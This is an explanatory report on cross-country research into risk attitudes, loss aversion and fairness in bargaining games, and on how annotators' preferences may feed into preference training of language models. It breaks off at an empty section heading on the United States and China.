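# Cultural variation in risk, loss and fairness attitudes, and whose preferences language models learn

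## Gambles, fair shares and training on human ratings

People differ in how they respond to risk, possible losses and unequal divisions of money. Economists and psychologists have measured these attitudes in many countries by giving people the same small choices, such as whether to take a bet with stated odds or how to divide a sum of cash with a stranger. Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and those people's attitudes to risk, loss and fairness may influence their judgments.

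### Gambles and losses

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, found by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. Someone who would rather take a sure $50, or even a sure $40, is risk averse. Someone who turns down a sure $60 to keep the gamble is risk seeking. A person's certainty equivalent is the sure amount they find exactly as good as the gamble. It is a useful measure because it expresses their attitude to risk as a sum of money.

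Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, worked out certainty equivalents from choices instead of asking for them outright. A computer showed each participant a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the participant chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven, closer together, narrowed the range. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount the participant took and the highest they refused. For gambles on $100 or nothing, the medians were these:

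| Chance | Average win or loss | Certainty equivalent of winning $100 | Certainty equivalent of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | −$8 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | −$23.50 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | −$42 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | −$63 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | −$84 |

When a gain was likely, participants accepted a sure amount smaller than the gamble's average payoff. When a loss was likely, they preferred gambling to paying the average loss to avoid the risk. Both preferences reversed when the chances were small. Participants would pay more than the average payoff for a 5% chance of winning, as buyers of lottery tickets do, and more than the average loss to avoid a 5% chance of losing, as buyers of insurance do. Of the 25 participants, 22 showed all four tendencies.

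The participants were paid a flat fee to choose between imaginary sums, which is a fair reason to doubt the results. In response, Tversky and Kahneman cited an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which master's students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Those students still valued a 5% chance of winning at three times its average payoff.

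Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, accounts for this pattern with two curves. One converts probabilities into decision weights. People act as if small chances were bigger than they are, and middling and large chances smaller, so that a step from 90% to certainty moves them more than a step from 30% to 40%. The other curve, the value function, converts money into subjective value:

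v(z) = z^α for gains (z ≥ 0)

v(z) = −λ(−z)^α for losses (z < 0)

Here z is the distance from the reference point, the outcome that counts as neither a gain nor a loss. Often the reference point is what the person has now. The exponent α sets the curvature. At α = 1, a second hundred dollars is worth as much as the first. At 0.88, the median in the 1992 experiment, doubling a gain multiplies its value by about 1.84. The loss aversion coefficient, λ, sets how heavily a loss counts relative to an equal gain. Its median among the same 25 graduate students was 2.25, a figure that is often quoted.

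The value curve and the weighting curve each lower the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $200 or nothing. The value curve alone, with α = 0.88, lowers it from $100 to about $91. The fitted weighting curve gives an even chance of a gain a weight of only about 42%, and including it lowers the certainty equivalent to about $75. The participants' median was $76.

Moving the reference point changes what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman offered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, and asked how large the win would have to be if the possible loss grew to $50. The median answer was $112, which is $62 more in winnings to make up for $30 more in possible losses. When they added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose money, making the worse outcome $30 lower required raising the better one by only $29.

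### What λ measures

For simplicity, suppose that value is linear (α = 1) and that both outcomes of an even gamble carry equal weight. A person can lose 100 or win G. The gamble is worth ½G − ½(100λ), so they accept it when G exceeds 100λ. At λ = 1, they accept any win above 100. At λ = 2.25, the win has to exceed 225, so they turn down a gamble with a win of 200 even though it would earn 50 on average. At λ = 0.8, they are loss tolerant and accept any win above 80, including wins between 80 and 100, for which the gamble loses money on average.

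Participants' actual answers in 1992 were close to this. The median participant wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. For a possible loss of $25 they wanted $61, or 2.44 times the loss, and for $150 they wanted $280, or 1.87 times. These ratios differ from 2.25 because that number came from fitting the whole model, including its curvature and weights, to each participant, and any estimate of λ depends on what else is in the model.

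λ is easy to confuse with curvature because both can make a person look cautious. Ana and Ben are two hypothetical people who weigh even chances equally. Ana has a curved value function and no loss aversion (α = 0.88, λ = 1), while Ben has a straight value function and strong loss aversion (α = 1, λ = 2.25).

- Offered a sure 100 or an even chance of 200, Ana takes the sure amount. Ben does not mind which he gets.
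- Offered an even chance to lose 100 or win 150, Ana accepts. Ben refuses, because he wants more than 225.
- Facing a sure loss of 100 or an even chance of losing 200, Ana gambles. Ben again does not mind, since his λ multiplies both options and drops out.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) note in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that only gambles that mix gains with losses can reveal the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, because it cancels when every outcome is a loss. It does not appear in gambles with only gains, so a survey that offers only possible winnings provides no information about loss aversion, however many countries it covers.

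Estimates of λ can also depend on the unit of money. Brown and colleagues point out that this happens when gains and losses have different exponents, as some researchers allow. With exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a λ of 2.25 in dollars becomes about 1.42 if the same choices are recorded in cents. The problem doesn't arise when the two exponents are equal, as in the formula above, but it can distort comparisons between studies that pay people in different currencies.

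### Dividing money

Testing attitudes to fairness requires a second person. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both players cared only about their own money, the responder would accept any positive amount, and the proposer would offer the smallest one possible.

*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers in the ultimatum game offer around 40–50% of the sum on average, and most commonly an even split. Responders nearly always accept such offers. Acceptance falls as offers shrink, and quickly gets close to zero below 20%. A responder who rejects 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to deprive the proposer of 80. A few people also reject offers of more than half.

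A rejection is therefore fairly clear evidence that the responder cares about something besides their own payoff. A generous offer is harder to interpret, because the proposer may want to be fair or may fear a refusal. Responders refuse often enough that offering 40–50% also earns the proposer the most. Offers also reflect the proposer's attitude to risk, since a low offer is a gamble.

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the result. The dictator has no reason to fear rejection, so anything they hand over is a gift. Comparing the two games gives a rough idea of how much of an ultimatum offer comes from generosity and how much from fear of rejection.

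What people count as a fair share depends on what they think each side has earned, so neither game measures a fixed taste for equality. Players usually receive the money as a windfall, and an even split is an obvious way to share a windfall. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned off the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, and offers fell to around a third of the sum. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues gave the proposer's role to whoever scored better on a quiz, which also made equal splits less common.

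### Training a model on human judgments

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or word fragment. At this stage, the model is better at continuing a passage than at answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a large model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Developers next train the model on sample questions with good replies, which teaches it the format of an answer.

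Preference optimization usually follows. Its classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it runs like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. An annotator, a person who rates or compares answers to produce training data, picks the better one. In some schemes the annotator sees a single answer and marks it as good or bad.
3. Developers train another model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. It can then give a score to any answer, including answers that no person has read.
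4. Developers adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes the standard training loop, in which annotators compare answers in pairs.

The 2025 paper calls collecting these comparisons a critical bottleneck, since getting people to make them is slow and expensive. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the last step as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering the probability of the others.

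Developers train a reward model to score answers in place of people, because having a person score every answer would cost far too much (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). A model trained only to maximize this score can stop writing grammatical text, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some newer methods simplify the process. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, needs only the labels "desirable" and "undesirable", and adapts its formula from the value function described above.

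Annotators' attitudes are only one of several influences on a finished model. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process that now also includes tasks with checkable answers, where annotators' taste matters less. Preference training deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. The leading companies still use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks. It also says that the later stages of training aim at the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave.

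### Where the two meet

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to withhold rent over a broken boiler. One answer recommends a course of action, and the other advises seeing a lawyer first. The direct answer has a 60% chance of leaving the tenant 100 units better off than the cautious one, and a 40% chance of leaving them 100 units worse off. An annotator with linear value and λ = 1, who weighs losses and gains equally, values the direct answer at 60 − 40 = 20 and prefers it. An annotator with λ = 2.25 values it at 60 − 90 = −30 and prefers the cautious one. They agree about the odds but weigh losses differently, which raises the question of whose weighing a model learns from their ratings.

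The example assumes that people judge text the way they judge bets, which the experiments with money do not establish. A participant in a gambling experiment sees exact sums and odds, and imagines the result happening to them. An annotator sees two paragraphs, has to guess what might go wrong, and will not lose their own heating if it does. Even when all the gambles involve money, people's attitude to one kind can be a poor guide to their attitude to another. In the 1992 experiment, people's valuations of likely gains had a correlation of only 0.05 with their valuations of unlikely losses, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. This is weak evidence because there were only 25 participants and their responses were noisy, but it is a reason to measure directly how annotators judge answers instead of inferring it from their choices between bets.

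## Loss aversion across populations

The familiar λ of 2.25 came from 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast. Brown and colleagues note that finance researchers still use that figure to simulate how investors behave, although Tversky and Kahneman reported only the median, without an average or any measure of how much the students differed. Researchers have since estimated λ for students in dozens of countries and for representative samples of whole populations. Most of their averages are below 2.25, and about half of American adults seem to be loss tolerant, with a λ below 1.

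### The average of many studies

Brown and colleagues gathered 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean was 1.97, higher than the median of 1.69 because a few very high estimates pulled it up. After accounting for the many articles that reported several estimates, the team put the average between 1.8 and 2.1.

In 2018, Lukasz Walasek and colleagues estimated a loss aversion coefficient of 1.31. At that value, someone facing an even chance of losing $100 would want a possible win of about $131, compared with about $197 if the coefficient were 1.97.

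Brown and colleagues used each estimate as originally reported, regardless of the formula behind it, and included evidence from stock prices and television game shows as well as experiments. Walasek's team used only published experiments with gambles that mix gains and losses, and only those with raw data they could reanalyse. They fitted a single formula to every dataset, producing 19 estimates from 17 articles.

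Using one formula makes the estimates easier to compare and prevents the original authors from choosing, among several reasonable models, the one with the most familiar λ. There is some reason to worry about such choices. *Looming Large or Seeming Small* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) quotes two economists who observed that colleagues eyed estimates far from two "with great suspicion". It adds that both teams found signs of publication bias, which would arise if high values of λ were easier to publish than low ones. However, the 17 articles are a small and possibly unusual collection, and their results varied widely. The average λ is probably between 1.3 and 2, at least for the sort of people who take part in these experiments.

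About 94% of the estimates that Brown and colleagues collected were above 1. This does not mean that 94% of people are loss averse, because each estimate summarizes a whole sample, and a sample averaging 1.7 can include many people below 1. Chapman and colleagues found eleven earlier studies, mostly of students, that reported λ for each person. On average, 33% of participants were loss tolerant.

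### Comparing countries

Wang, Rieger and Hens (2020), in *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion*, compared 53 countries by surveying about 7,000 people, mainly university students. The loss questions described a hypothetical 50-50 gamble with a stated loss, and the students wrote down the smallest win that would make them accept it. Because open questions like these produce some extremely large answers, the team dropped the top and bottom 5% of values. Each country's score is the median of its students' values, as Rieger (2020) explains in *Uncertainty avoidance, loss aversion and stock market participation*.

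An earlier report on 45 countries, *Prospect Theory around the World* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2011), described the differences in loss aversion as substantial. *Loss Aversion around the World* (Xie, Hwang and Pantelous, 2017) gives the 53-country survey's average loss aversion for 25 of its countries as 2.01, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If the country scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of those 25 lie between 1.6 and 2.4.

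*Supplement to “All over the map”* (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) provides a second set of loss aversion estimates by country, based on the choices of 2,939 students in 30 countries. The next section describes the experiment. The table shows the estimates for twelve of these countries, first assuming a linear value function and then allowing it to curve.

| Country | λ, linear value | λ, curved value |
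|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| United States | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| China | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Japan | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Vietnam | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Russia | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Ethiopia | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| India | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Nigeria | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| United Kingdom | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Nicaragua | 2.9 | 2.4 |

Each value is the American figure plus the country's estimated difference from the United States. The values are for men, and women's were slightly lower. Both columns describe the same choices. Some of what looks like loss aversion in a linear model shows up as curvature once the model allows for it, so the British figure drops from 2.9 to 2.3 and the German one comes close to 1.

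The estimates are also rough. In the linear model, only 13 of the other 29 countries differ significantly from the United States at the 5% level, and all 13 have a higher λ. Students in some of the countries with a high λ also answered much less consistently. The random element in students' choices was more than twice as large in Nigeria and Nicaragua as in the United States, which makes λ harder to estimate precisely there.

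In l'Haridon and Vieider's experiment, poorer countries tend to have a higher λ, though the United Kingdom is a clear exception. Wang and colleagues found no significant link with national income, while Xie and colleagues found that λ rises with income. Xie and colleagues estimated λ from how pension funds in 31 countries divide their money among shares, bonds and other assets. An advantage of this method is that it uses real decisions about large sums. But their λ was 0.33 for Greece and −0.11 for Iceland, and they attributed such values mainly to poor returns on risky assets there. Their estimates therefore reflect market performance as well as attitudes to losses. They agree moderately with the student survey's results (a rank correlation of 0.44), but only after six countries are excluded, including all four with a λ below 1. Together, these studies don't establish whether people in rich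 or poor countries are more loss averse.

### Does culture explain the differences?

Wang and colleagues also asked the students a set of questions from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries on several cultural dimensions. As they had predicted, loss aversion was higher in countries with high scores for individualism, power distance and masculinity. Xie and colleagues set out why each might matter:

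- In individualist societies, people rely less on a group. With less support from others, they may have more to fear from a loss.
- Power distance is the extent to which less powerful people accept inequalities of power. People who feel helpless may try harder to avoid losses.
- Masculinity is Hofstede's name for a stress on achievement, assertiveness and material success, which may make a failure more painful.

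Loss aversion was less strongly linked to a fourth dimension, uncertainty avoidance, which is discomfort with unclear or unpredictable situations. Wang and colleagues also found that loss aversion was related to the mix of major religions in a country.

L'Haridon and Vieider measured the same four dimensions for each participant and compared people within the same country. Their masculinity scale, for example, included the statement that a professional career matters more for men than for women. Only masculinity predicted λ. Individualism and power distance did not, and neither did religious affiliation at the 5% level. Even the masculinity result could be due to chance, because the researchers tested four scales against six features of people's choices, and about one in 24 such tests will pass the 5% threshold by chance.

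Both findings could be correct, because one compares countries and the other compares individuals. Individualist countries might have a higher average λ for reasons unrelated to how individualist each citizen is, such as their welfare systems or how students there understand the survey. Rieger's work on share ownership shows how much results for countries and individuals can differ. Across 23 countries, loss aversion had a correlation of −0.51 with stock market participation, but among 2,211 individuals in Europe and East Asia, it explained only 0.2% of the variation in willingness to buy shares.

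### Repeating the 1979 questions

In 2020, Kai Ruggeri of Columbia University and colleagues published a direct replication of the experiment behind the first version of prospect theory. They put 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, in 13 languages, and changed only the sums of money. The original results replicated for 94% of the questions when all the countries were pooled, and for 69% to 94% within single countries.

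A question replicated if significantly more people chose the option favored in 1979 than chose the alternative. This tests only the direction of the preference, so in a large sample, a drop from 80% preferring a sure amount in the original experiment to 60% now would still count as a success. In individual countries, 77% of the effects were smaller than the originals. The weakest finding was the reversal from caution over gains to risk seeking over losses, which appeared in 73% of the tests across questions and countries.

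The replication is good evidence that the general pattern of choices in prospect theory extends well beyond the original participants, but it provides no estimate of λ because none of the gambles mixed gains with losses. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's press release, *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, obscures this by defining loss aversion as a preference for small guaranteed outcomes over larger risky ones. That preference is risk aversion, which a person can have without being loss averse (λ = 1).

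### Loss tolerance in the United States

Chapman and colleagues measured λ for individual Americans. They surveyed nationally representative samples of 2,000 adults in 2015 and another 1,000 in 2020, and gave very similar surveys to two groups of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Participants' choices could affect how much they earned.

One question offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses $1 on average, so anyone with linear value who accepts it has a λ below 0.83. It was accepted by 28% of the students and 60% of the representative sample. The 87 experts asked to predict these results guessed 31% for the students on average, which was close, and 30% for the general public, which was half the actual rate. Only 10% of the experts said they would take the bet themselves.

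A single bet cannot separate loss aversion from curvature, so the team also asked each person a series of questions that adapted to their earlier answers. Accepting an unfavourable bet could lead to a worse one, and refusing it to a better one. A 20-question series classed 57% of the 2020 sample as loss tolerant, compared with 32% of students. With a 10-question series, the figures were 47% and 22%. The 2015 survey also used the shorter series, and its figures were 55% and 16%. The team initially set λ at about 2.3, so a person's estimate fell below 1 only after a run of contrary answers.

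In the longer series, a third of the representative sample had a λ under 0.57, meaning they would risk $100 for a chance to win less than $60. Another third had a λ above 1.23. If the people who rate a model's answers resembled this sample, their attitudes to losses would vary widely even if they were all American.

Ordinary Americans were bolder than students when they could lose money, but the survey suggests this is not because they like gambling more in general. When participants could only gain, choosing between a sure $5.90 and an even chance of $15 or nothing, 39% of the general sample took the gamble, compared with 49% of students.

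A more serious worry is that nobody lost their own money. Collecting money from survey participants is difficult, so the researchers gave them points at the start, worth $15 in the longer series, and deducted any losses from those. People may bet more freely with money they have just received, which economists call the house money effect. To test for this effect, Chapman and colleagues fitted a model in which participants added the starting money to every outcome and so never saw a loss. It correctly predicted 59% of choices in the longer series and 54% in the shorter one, little better than guessing. The model with a reference point of zero correctly predicted 74% and 91%.

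This is strong evidence that participants registered losses as losses, but weaker evidence that losing a gift hurts as much as losing wages. The team does cite an earlier experiment in which people behaved similarly whether they lost gifted money or their own. The survey choices are also consistent with behaviour outside the survey. Loss-tolerant people had gambled more recently and kept a larger share of their financial assets in stocks, and they had fewer assets overall. The team limits its conclusion to small stakes, so it doesn't cover how the same people would treat a possible loss of $10,000.

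Careless answers do not account for the apparent loss tolerance. About 90% of participants passed three attention checks, and 53% of those who passed were loss tolerant. Among the slower half of participants, 58% were loss tolerant. Tiredness does not account for it either, since loss tolerance was more common when the 20 questions came early in the survey (62%) than late (53%). The estimates were also fairly stable. Of the people the 2015 survey classed as loss tolerant, 71% were classed the same way about six months later.

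### Cognitive ability

The strongest predictor of λ in the American data was cognitive ability, measured with nine reasoning questions. People with higher scores were more loss averse. The lowest-scoring third accepted 60% of the unfavourable bets that mixed gains and losses, while the highest-scoring third accepted 35%. The gap was smaller on favourable bets, where the lowest-scoring third accepted 74% and the highest-scoring third 65%. Both groups made less money on average than they could have, the lower scorers because they took bad bets and the higher scorers because they refused good ones.

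This helps to explain why estimates of λ from university laboratories are so high. The people in the representative sample who most resembled students were Americans under 35 with a college education, and 31% of them were loss tolerant, about the same as in the student group. A sample of graduate students from elite universities is likely to overstate how loss averse the public is.

In Europe, Meissner, Gassmann and colleagues (2022), in *Individual characteristics associated with risk and time preferences*, also found more loss aversion among people who did well on a reasoning test. In L'Haridon and Vieider's data, however, students with better grades had a slightly lower λ. Grades compare people who have already got into a university, so they may measure something different from ability in the general population. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the American pattern holds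 everywhere.

Findings on other personal characteristics are less consistent. In Europe, λ was lower among men, older people and people with higher incomes. In the United States, people with higher incomes were more loss averse, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for education and cognitive ability.

### Why a large European survey found more loss aversion

Meissner and colleagues surveyed 12,612 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, using samples designed to be representative by age, sex and region. They estimated the loss aversion coefficient λ at 1.93, far above the value expected if half of Europeans were loss tolerant.

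The choices on offer probably account for part of the gap. Participants worked down a list of seven pairs of gambles and picked one from each pair. In the first pair, both gambles turned on the toss of a coin. One paid €100 or lost €20, and the other paid €150 or lost €100. With linear value, a person is indifferent between them when

100 − 20λ = 150 − 100λ

which gives λ = 0.625. In the second pair, the dividing line is already at 1.19, and by the seventh it is at 4.83. The list can therefore identify people as loss tolerant only if their λ is below 0.625. Someone at 0.8 answers in the same way as someone at 1.1. Someone who switches near the middle of the list, because the middle feels like a sensible place to switch, appears to have a λ of around 2.

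People answered partly at random, and the fitted model treats about 45% of choices as coin tosses. It is meant to filter these out, but the data still can't support an estimate to two decimal places. People with a small chance of real payment were less loss averse than people whose choices were purely hypothetical. The students in the 53-country survey made hypothetical choices.

Other common tests give people similarly few chances to show loss tolerance. Gächter (2021) describes a menu of six coin tosses, each with a €6 win and a loss of between €2 and €7. Only the toss with the €7 loss is unfavourable. An earlier survey of the general population put the median λ at 2.38, but Chapman and colleagues make the same complaint about it, since none of its 56 gambles lost money on average. When they gave their own participants lists with enough unfavourable bets, 54% were loss tolerant on one type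 of list and 42% on another. The problem therefore seems to be the choice of gambles more than the format of the list.

Fairly similar people answering different questions could produce an average loss aversion of 1.93 in one survey and a sample in which half the people are loss tolerant in another. This doesn't prove that Europeans are as loss tolerant as Americans. The same caution applies to any ranking of countries that draws on studies with different methods.

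### Ownership

People often demand more to give up an object than they would pay to acquire it. Economists call this the endowment effect and usually explain it by loss aversion, since giving up a possession counts as a loss. Much of the evidence from outside industrial societies comes from experiments with goods, which are easier to run in some places than experiments with bets.

In 2014, Coren Apicella and colleagues reported an experiment with the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania. They gave each person one of two similar items at random and offered to swap it for the other. If people felt no attachment to their item, about half should accept. About half did in remote camps, but most people kept their item in camps with more contact with tourists and markets. Because the two groups share a language and ancestry, the difference suggests that the endowment effect, the tendency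 to favor what one already has, depends partly on experience of buying and selling. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to camps.

William Maddux and colleagues compared East Asian and Western participants in 2010 and found a larger endowment effect among the Westerners. They linked this to a stronger tendency among people in Western cultures to think well of themselves and, by extension, of the things they own.

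The experiments with the Hadza and with East Asians are better evidence about attachment to possessions than about gambles, so they don't establish that East Asians and remote Hadza groups have a lower λ. In both of their American samples, Chapman and colleagues found that most people showed an endowment effect, but it did not correlate with any of their measures of λ. A person who refuses to sell a mug for less than twice its price may still take the bet that risks $12 to win $10. Brown and colleagues left studies of buying and selling prices out of their average because most of the researchers who ran them had not set out to estimate λ, and converting the prices would have required imposing assumptions on other people's work.

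## Risk preferences between and within countries

Researchers have compared attitudes toward gambles with only gains or only losses in more countries and larger samples than they have compared loss aversion. In the most carefully controlled experiment, students in poorer countries took more risk on average than students in richer ones, even though richer people usually take more risk than poorer people in the same country. Both of these differences are smaller than the differences between individuals within a country.

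### A paid experiment in 30 countries

The λ values in the table above come from an experiment in which only one of the 28 gambles mixed gains and losses. *All over the map* (L'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) analysed the students' choices about all 28, of which 14 offered only gains and 13 only losses.

For each gamble, the students filled in a choice list on paper, comparing the gamble with a series of sure amounts. For an even chance of €20 or nothing, the sure amounts rose in equal steps from zero to €20. The point where a student switched from the gamble to the sure amount gave the certainty equivalent, as in the 1992 experiment. Because the sure amounts ran from the gamble's worst outcome to its best, the lists could measure any attitude to risk.

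At the end, the experimenters picked one choice at random and paid the student accordingly. Any loss came out of a sum the student had received beforehand, equal to the largest possible loss. A student who always chose the option with the higher average payoff could expect about €18 for an hour, including €4 for turning up.

The same sum could matter much more to a student in Ethiopia than to one in Belgium, so L'Haridon and Vieider used World Bank data to convert the stakes by purchasing power. For example, €20 became 120 birr in Ethiopia and 80 yuan in China. They checked the rates against the hourly wages of student assistants. In pilot sessions, varying the stakes by up to 20% did not affect the results, so modest conversion errors should not matter.

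In all 30 countries, students took more risk for gains when the chance of winning was small than when it was large. Students in poorer countries generally took more risk than those in richer ones with both gains and losses, though the pattern was less regular for losses. For gains, students in Germany, Australia and the United States were the most cautious, and those in Ethiopia, Peru, Nicaragua and Nigeria were among the boldest. Students in India were an exception, about as cautious as those in much richer countries.

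To put numbers on this, l'Haridon and Vieider assumed that value is linear over sums this small and let the weighting curve take up the rest:

w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^s)

Here w(p) is the decision weight a person gives to a chance p of winning, so a chance p of €20 is worth 20 × w(p). The exponent s measures sensitivity to probability, and a lower s flattens the middle of the curve. A higher b lowers every weight, which makes the person more pessimistic about winning. When both equal 1, weights are the same as probabilities. At American income levels, the estimates were s = 0.78 and b = 1.01. For a country with a twentieth of American income per head, they come to about 0.60 and 0.82. These values imply the following certainty equivalents for male students at public universities:

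| Chance of winning €20 | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent at American income | Certainty equivalent at a twentieth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | €2.50 | €3.40 | €5.60 |
| 50% | €10.00 | €9.40 | €10.40 |
| 87.5% | €17.50 | €16.20 | €15.70 |

The student in the poorer country would choose an even chance of €20 over a sure €10, which is risk seeking, and would pay more than twice the average payoff for a gamble with a one-in-eight chance of winning. When winning is very likely, this student is slightly less willing to take risks than the student in the richer country.

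Vieider and other colleagues tested whether students in poor countries are more risk tolerant because they come from unusually rich families. They gave the same type of task to a representative sample of rural Ethiopians, whose attitudes to risk were similar to those of the Ethiopian students. The rural Ethiopians were also more risk tolerant than the Western students. The link with national income also remained when l'Haridon and Vieider controlled for geography, legal systems, the quality of institutions and genetic diversity.

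### The risk–income puzzle

Within countries, poorer people usually take less risk than richer people, the opposite of what we would expect if poverty made people bold. Meissner and colleagues found less risk aversion among Europeans with higher incomes, and they also tallied earlier research. Of 96 results, 41 linked higher income to less risk aversion, 9 linked it to more, and 46 were not statistically significant, so the within-country pattern is common but far from universal. A sample from rural Ethiopia shows both the between-country and within-country patterns, since people there were more willing to take risks than Western students, and the better-off among them were more willing than the poor.

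The two patterns are compatible because the factors that raise a whole country's willingness to take risks may differ from those that create differences between people within it. Economists have proposed mechanisms that could produce both patterns. In a model by Oded Galor and Stelios Michalopoulos, risk-tolerant people have more descendants early in a country's development, when enterprise gives families an advantage, and cautious people have more later on. Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti focus on parents, who encourage a taste for risk in children they expect to become entrepreneurs.

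Bouchouicha and Vieider (2019), in *Growth, entrepreneurship, and risk-tolerance*, tested predictions from these models using a survey question answered by representative samples in 78 countries. They again found more risk tolerance in poorer countries and, within countries, among people with higher incomes. They also found that the higher a country's income, the fewer children risk-tolerant people had relative to cautious people. Galor and Michalopoulos's model predicts this pattern, but a comparison of countries at one time cannot show that attitudes evolved over generations.

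Oil exporters have high national incomes, but much of that money never reaches ordinary people. As l'Haridon and Vieider had expected, students in these countries behaved like students in poorer ones; they were less pessimistic about gains and made noisier choices. This suggests that living conditions matter more than official national income, though only a few of the 30 countries are oil exporters.

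### The Global Preference Survey

Students are a narrow group, and some countries in the experiment contributed fewer than 100 of them. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries. The polling company Gallup interviewed representative samples in 2012, mostly face to face, with a median of 1,000 people per country.

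The survey measured risk taking with two items. One was a chain of five hypothetical choices between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of a larger prize or nothing. Choosing the gamble raised the sure payment in the next question, and choosing the sure payment lowered it, which gave 32 possible levels of risk taking. The team scaled the amounts to each country's median household income. The other item asked people how willing they were to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10.

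Falk and colleagues chose these items by testing many candidate questions in Germany. Participants answered the questions and also made choices for real money, and the team kept the combination that best predicted the paid choices. The weights, 47% for the chain of gambles and 53% for the self-rating, came from the same test. Gallup then tried out the wording in 22 countries to see whether people understood it.

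The scores below are in standard deviations from the world average, which is set at zero.

| Region | Average risk taking | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.34 | 11 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 0.16 | 9 |
| United States, Canada and Australia | 0.15 | 3 |
| South America | −0.03 | 13 |
| South and East Asia | −0.10 | 13 |
| Western Europe | −0.11 | 11 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 | 16 |

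All ten of the most risk-tolerant countries in the survey are in Africa or the Middle East, which fits the student experiment. But the United States, Canada and Australia, all rich countries, also average above the world mean in risk tolerance in the survey, whereas American and Australian students were among the most cautious in the experiment.

Across the survey's 76 countries, average risk taking was unrelated to income per head. When Falk and colleagues compared countries with similar levels of patience, trust and willingness to punish unfairness, the more risk-tolerant countries were poorer, but this link was no longer statistically significant once they also accounted for geography and climate. The evidence for higher risk tolerance in Africa is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general rule that people in poorer countries take more risks.

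### How much a country reveals about a person

Falk and colleagues compared every pair of countries and found that 78% of the differences in average risk taking were significant at the 1% level. With about 1,000 people per country, even a modest difference will be significant. Yet only 9% of the variation in individual scores is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country.

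If 9% of the variance in risk preferences lies between countries, a typical country's average is 0.3 standard deviations from the world mean, because 0.3² = 0.09. Suppose two imaginary countries, A and B, average 0.3 and −0.3, and scores within each follow a bell curve. The standard deviation within each country is then about 0.95, since 0.95² is roughly 0.91, the remaining share of the variance.

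- Pick one person at random from each country. The person from A is the bolder of the two about 67% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.
- About 26% of the people in B are bolder than the average person in A.
- Someone who guesses that every person has the world average score will typically be off by 1. Using the right country average instead reduces the typical error to 0.95.

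Country is much more useful for predicting the average of a large group than for predicting one person's preferences. If 1,000 people from country A and 1,000 from country B took the survey, A's average would almost certainly be higher.

Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, because the same person may answer differently on another day. Falk and colleagues note that repeated answers to items like theirs usually correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for this error raises the share of variation that lies between countries to 15–18%. Even at 18%, the person from A would be bolder only about 75% of the time.

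L'Haridon and Vieider found a similar pattern among their students. Country accounted for 13% of the variation in pessimism about gains and 6% of the variation in optimism about losses. It accounted for over 30% of the variation in sensitivity to probability, and about as much for λ, so country's share depends on which part of a person's attitude to risk is measured. Adding personal characteristics, such as sex, height and subject of study, explained little more.

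In the Global Preference Survey, women scored nearly a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men on willingness to take risks, and they scored lower in 95% of countries. Older people and people who rated themselves as worse at mathematics were also more cautious. Country and these characteristics together explained only about 17% of the variation, so a developer who knew an annotator's country, age and sex would still know little about that person's attitude to risk.

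### The United States and China

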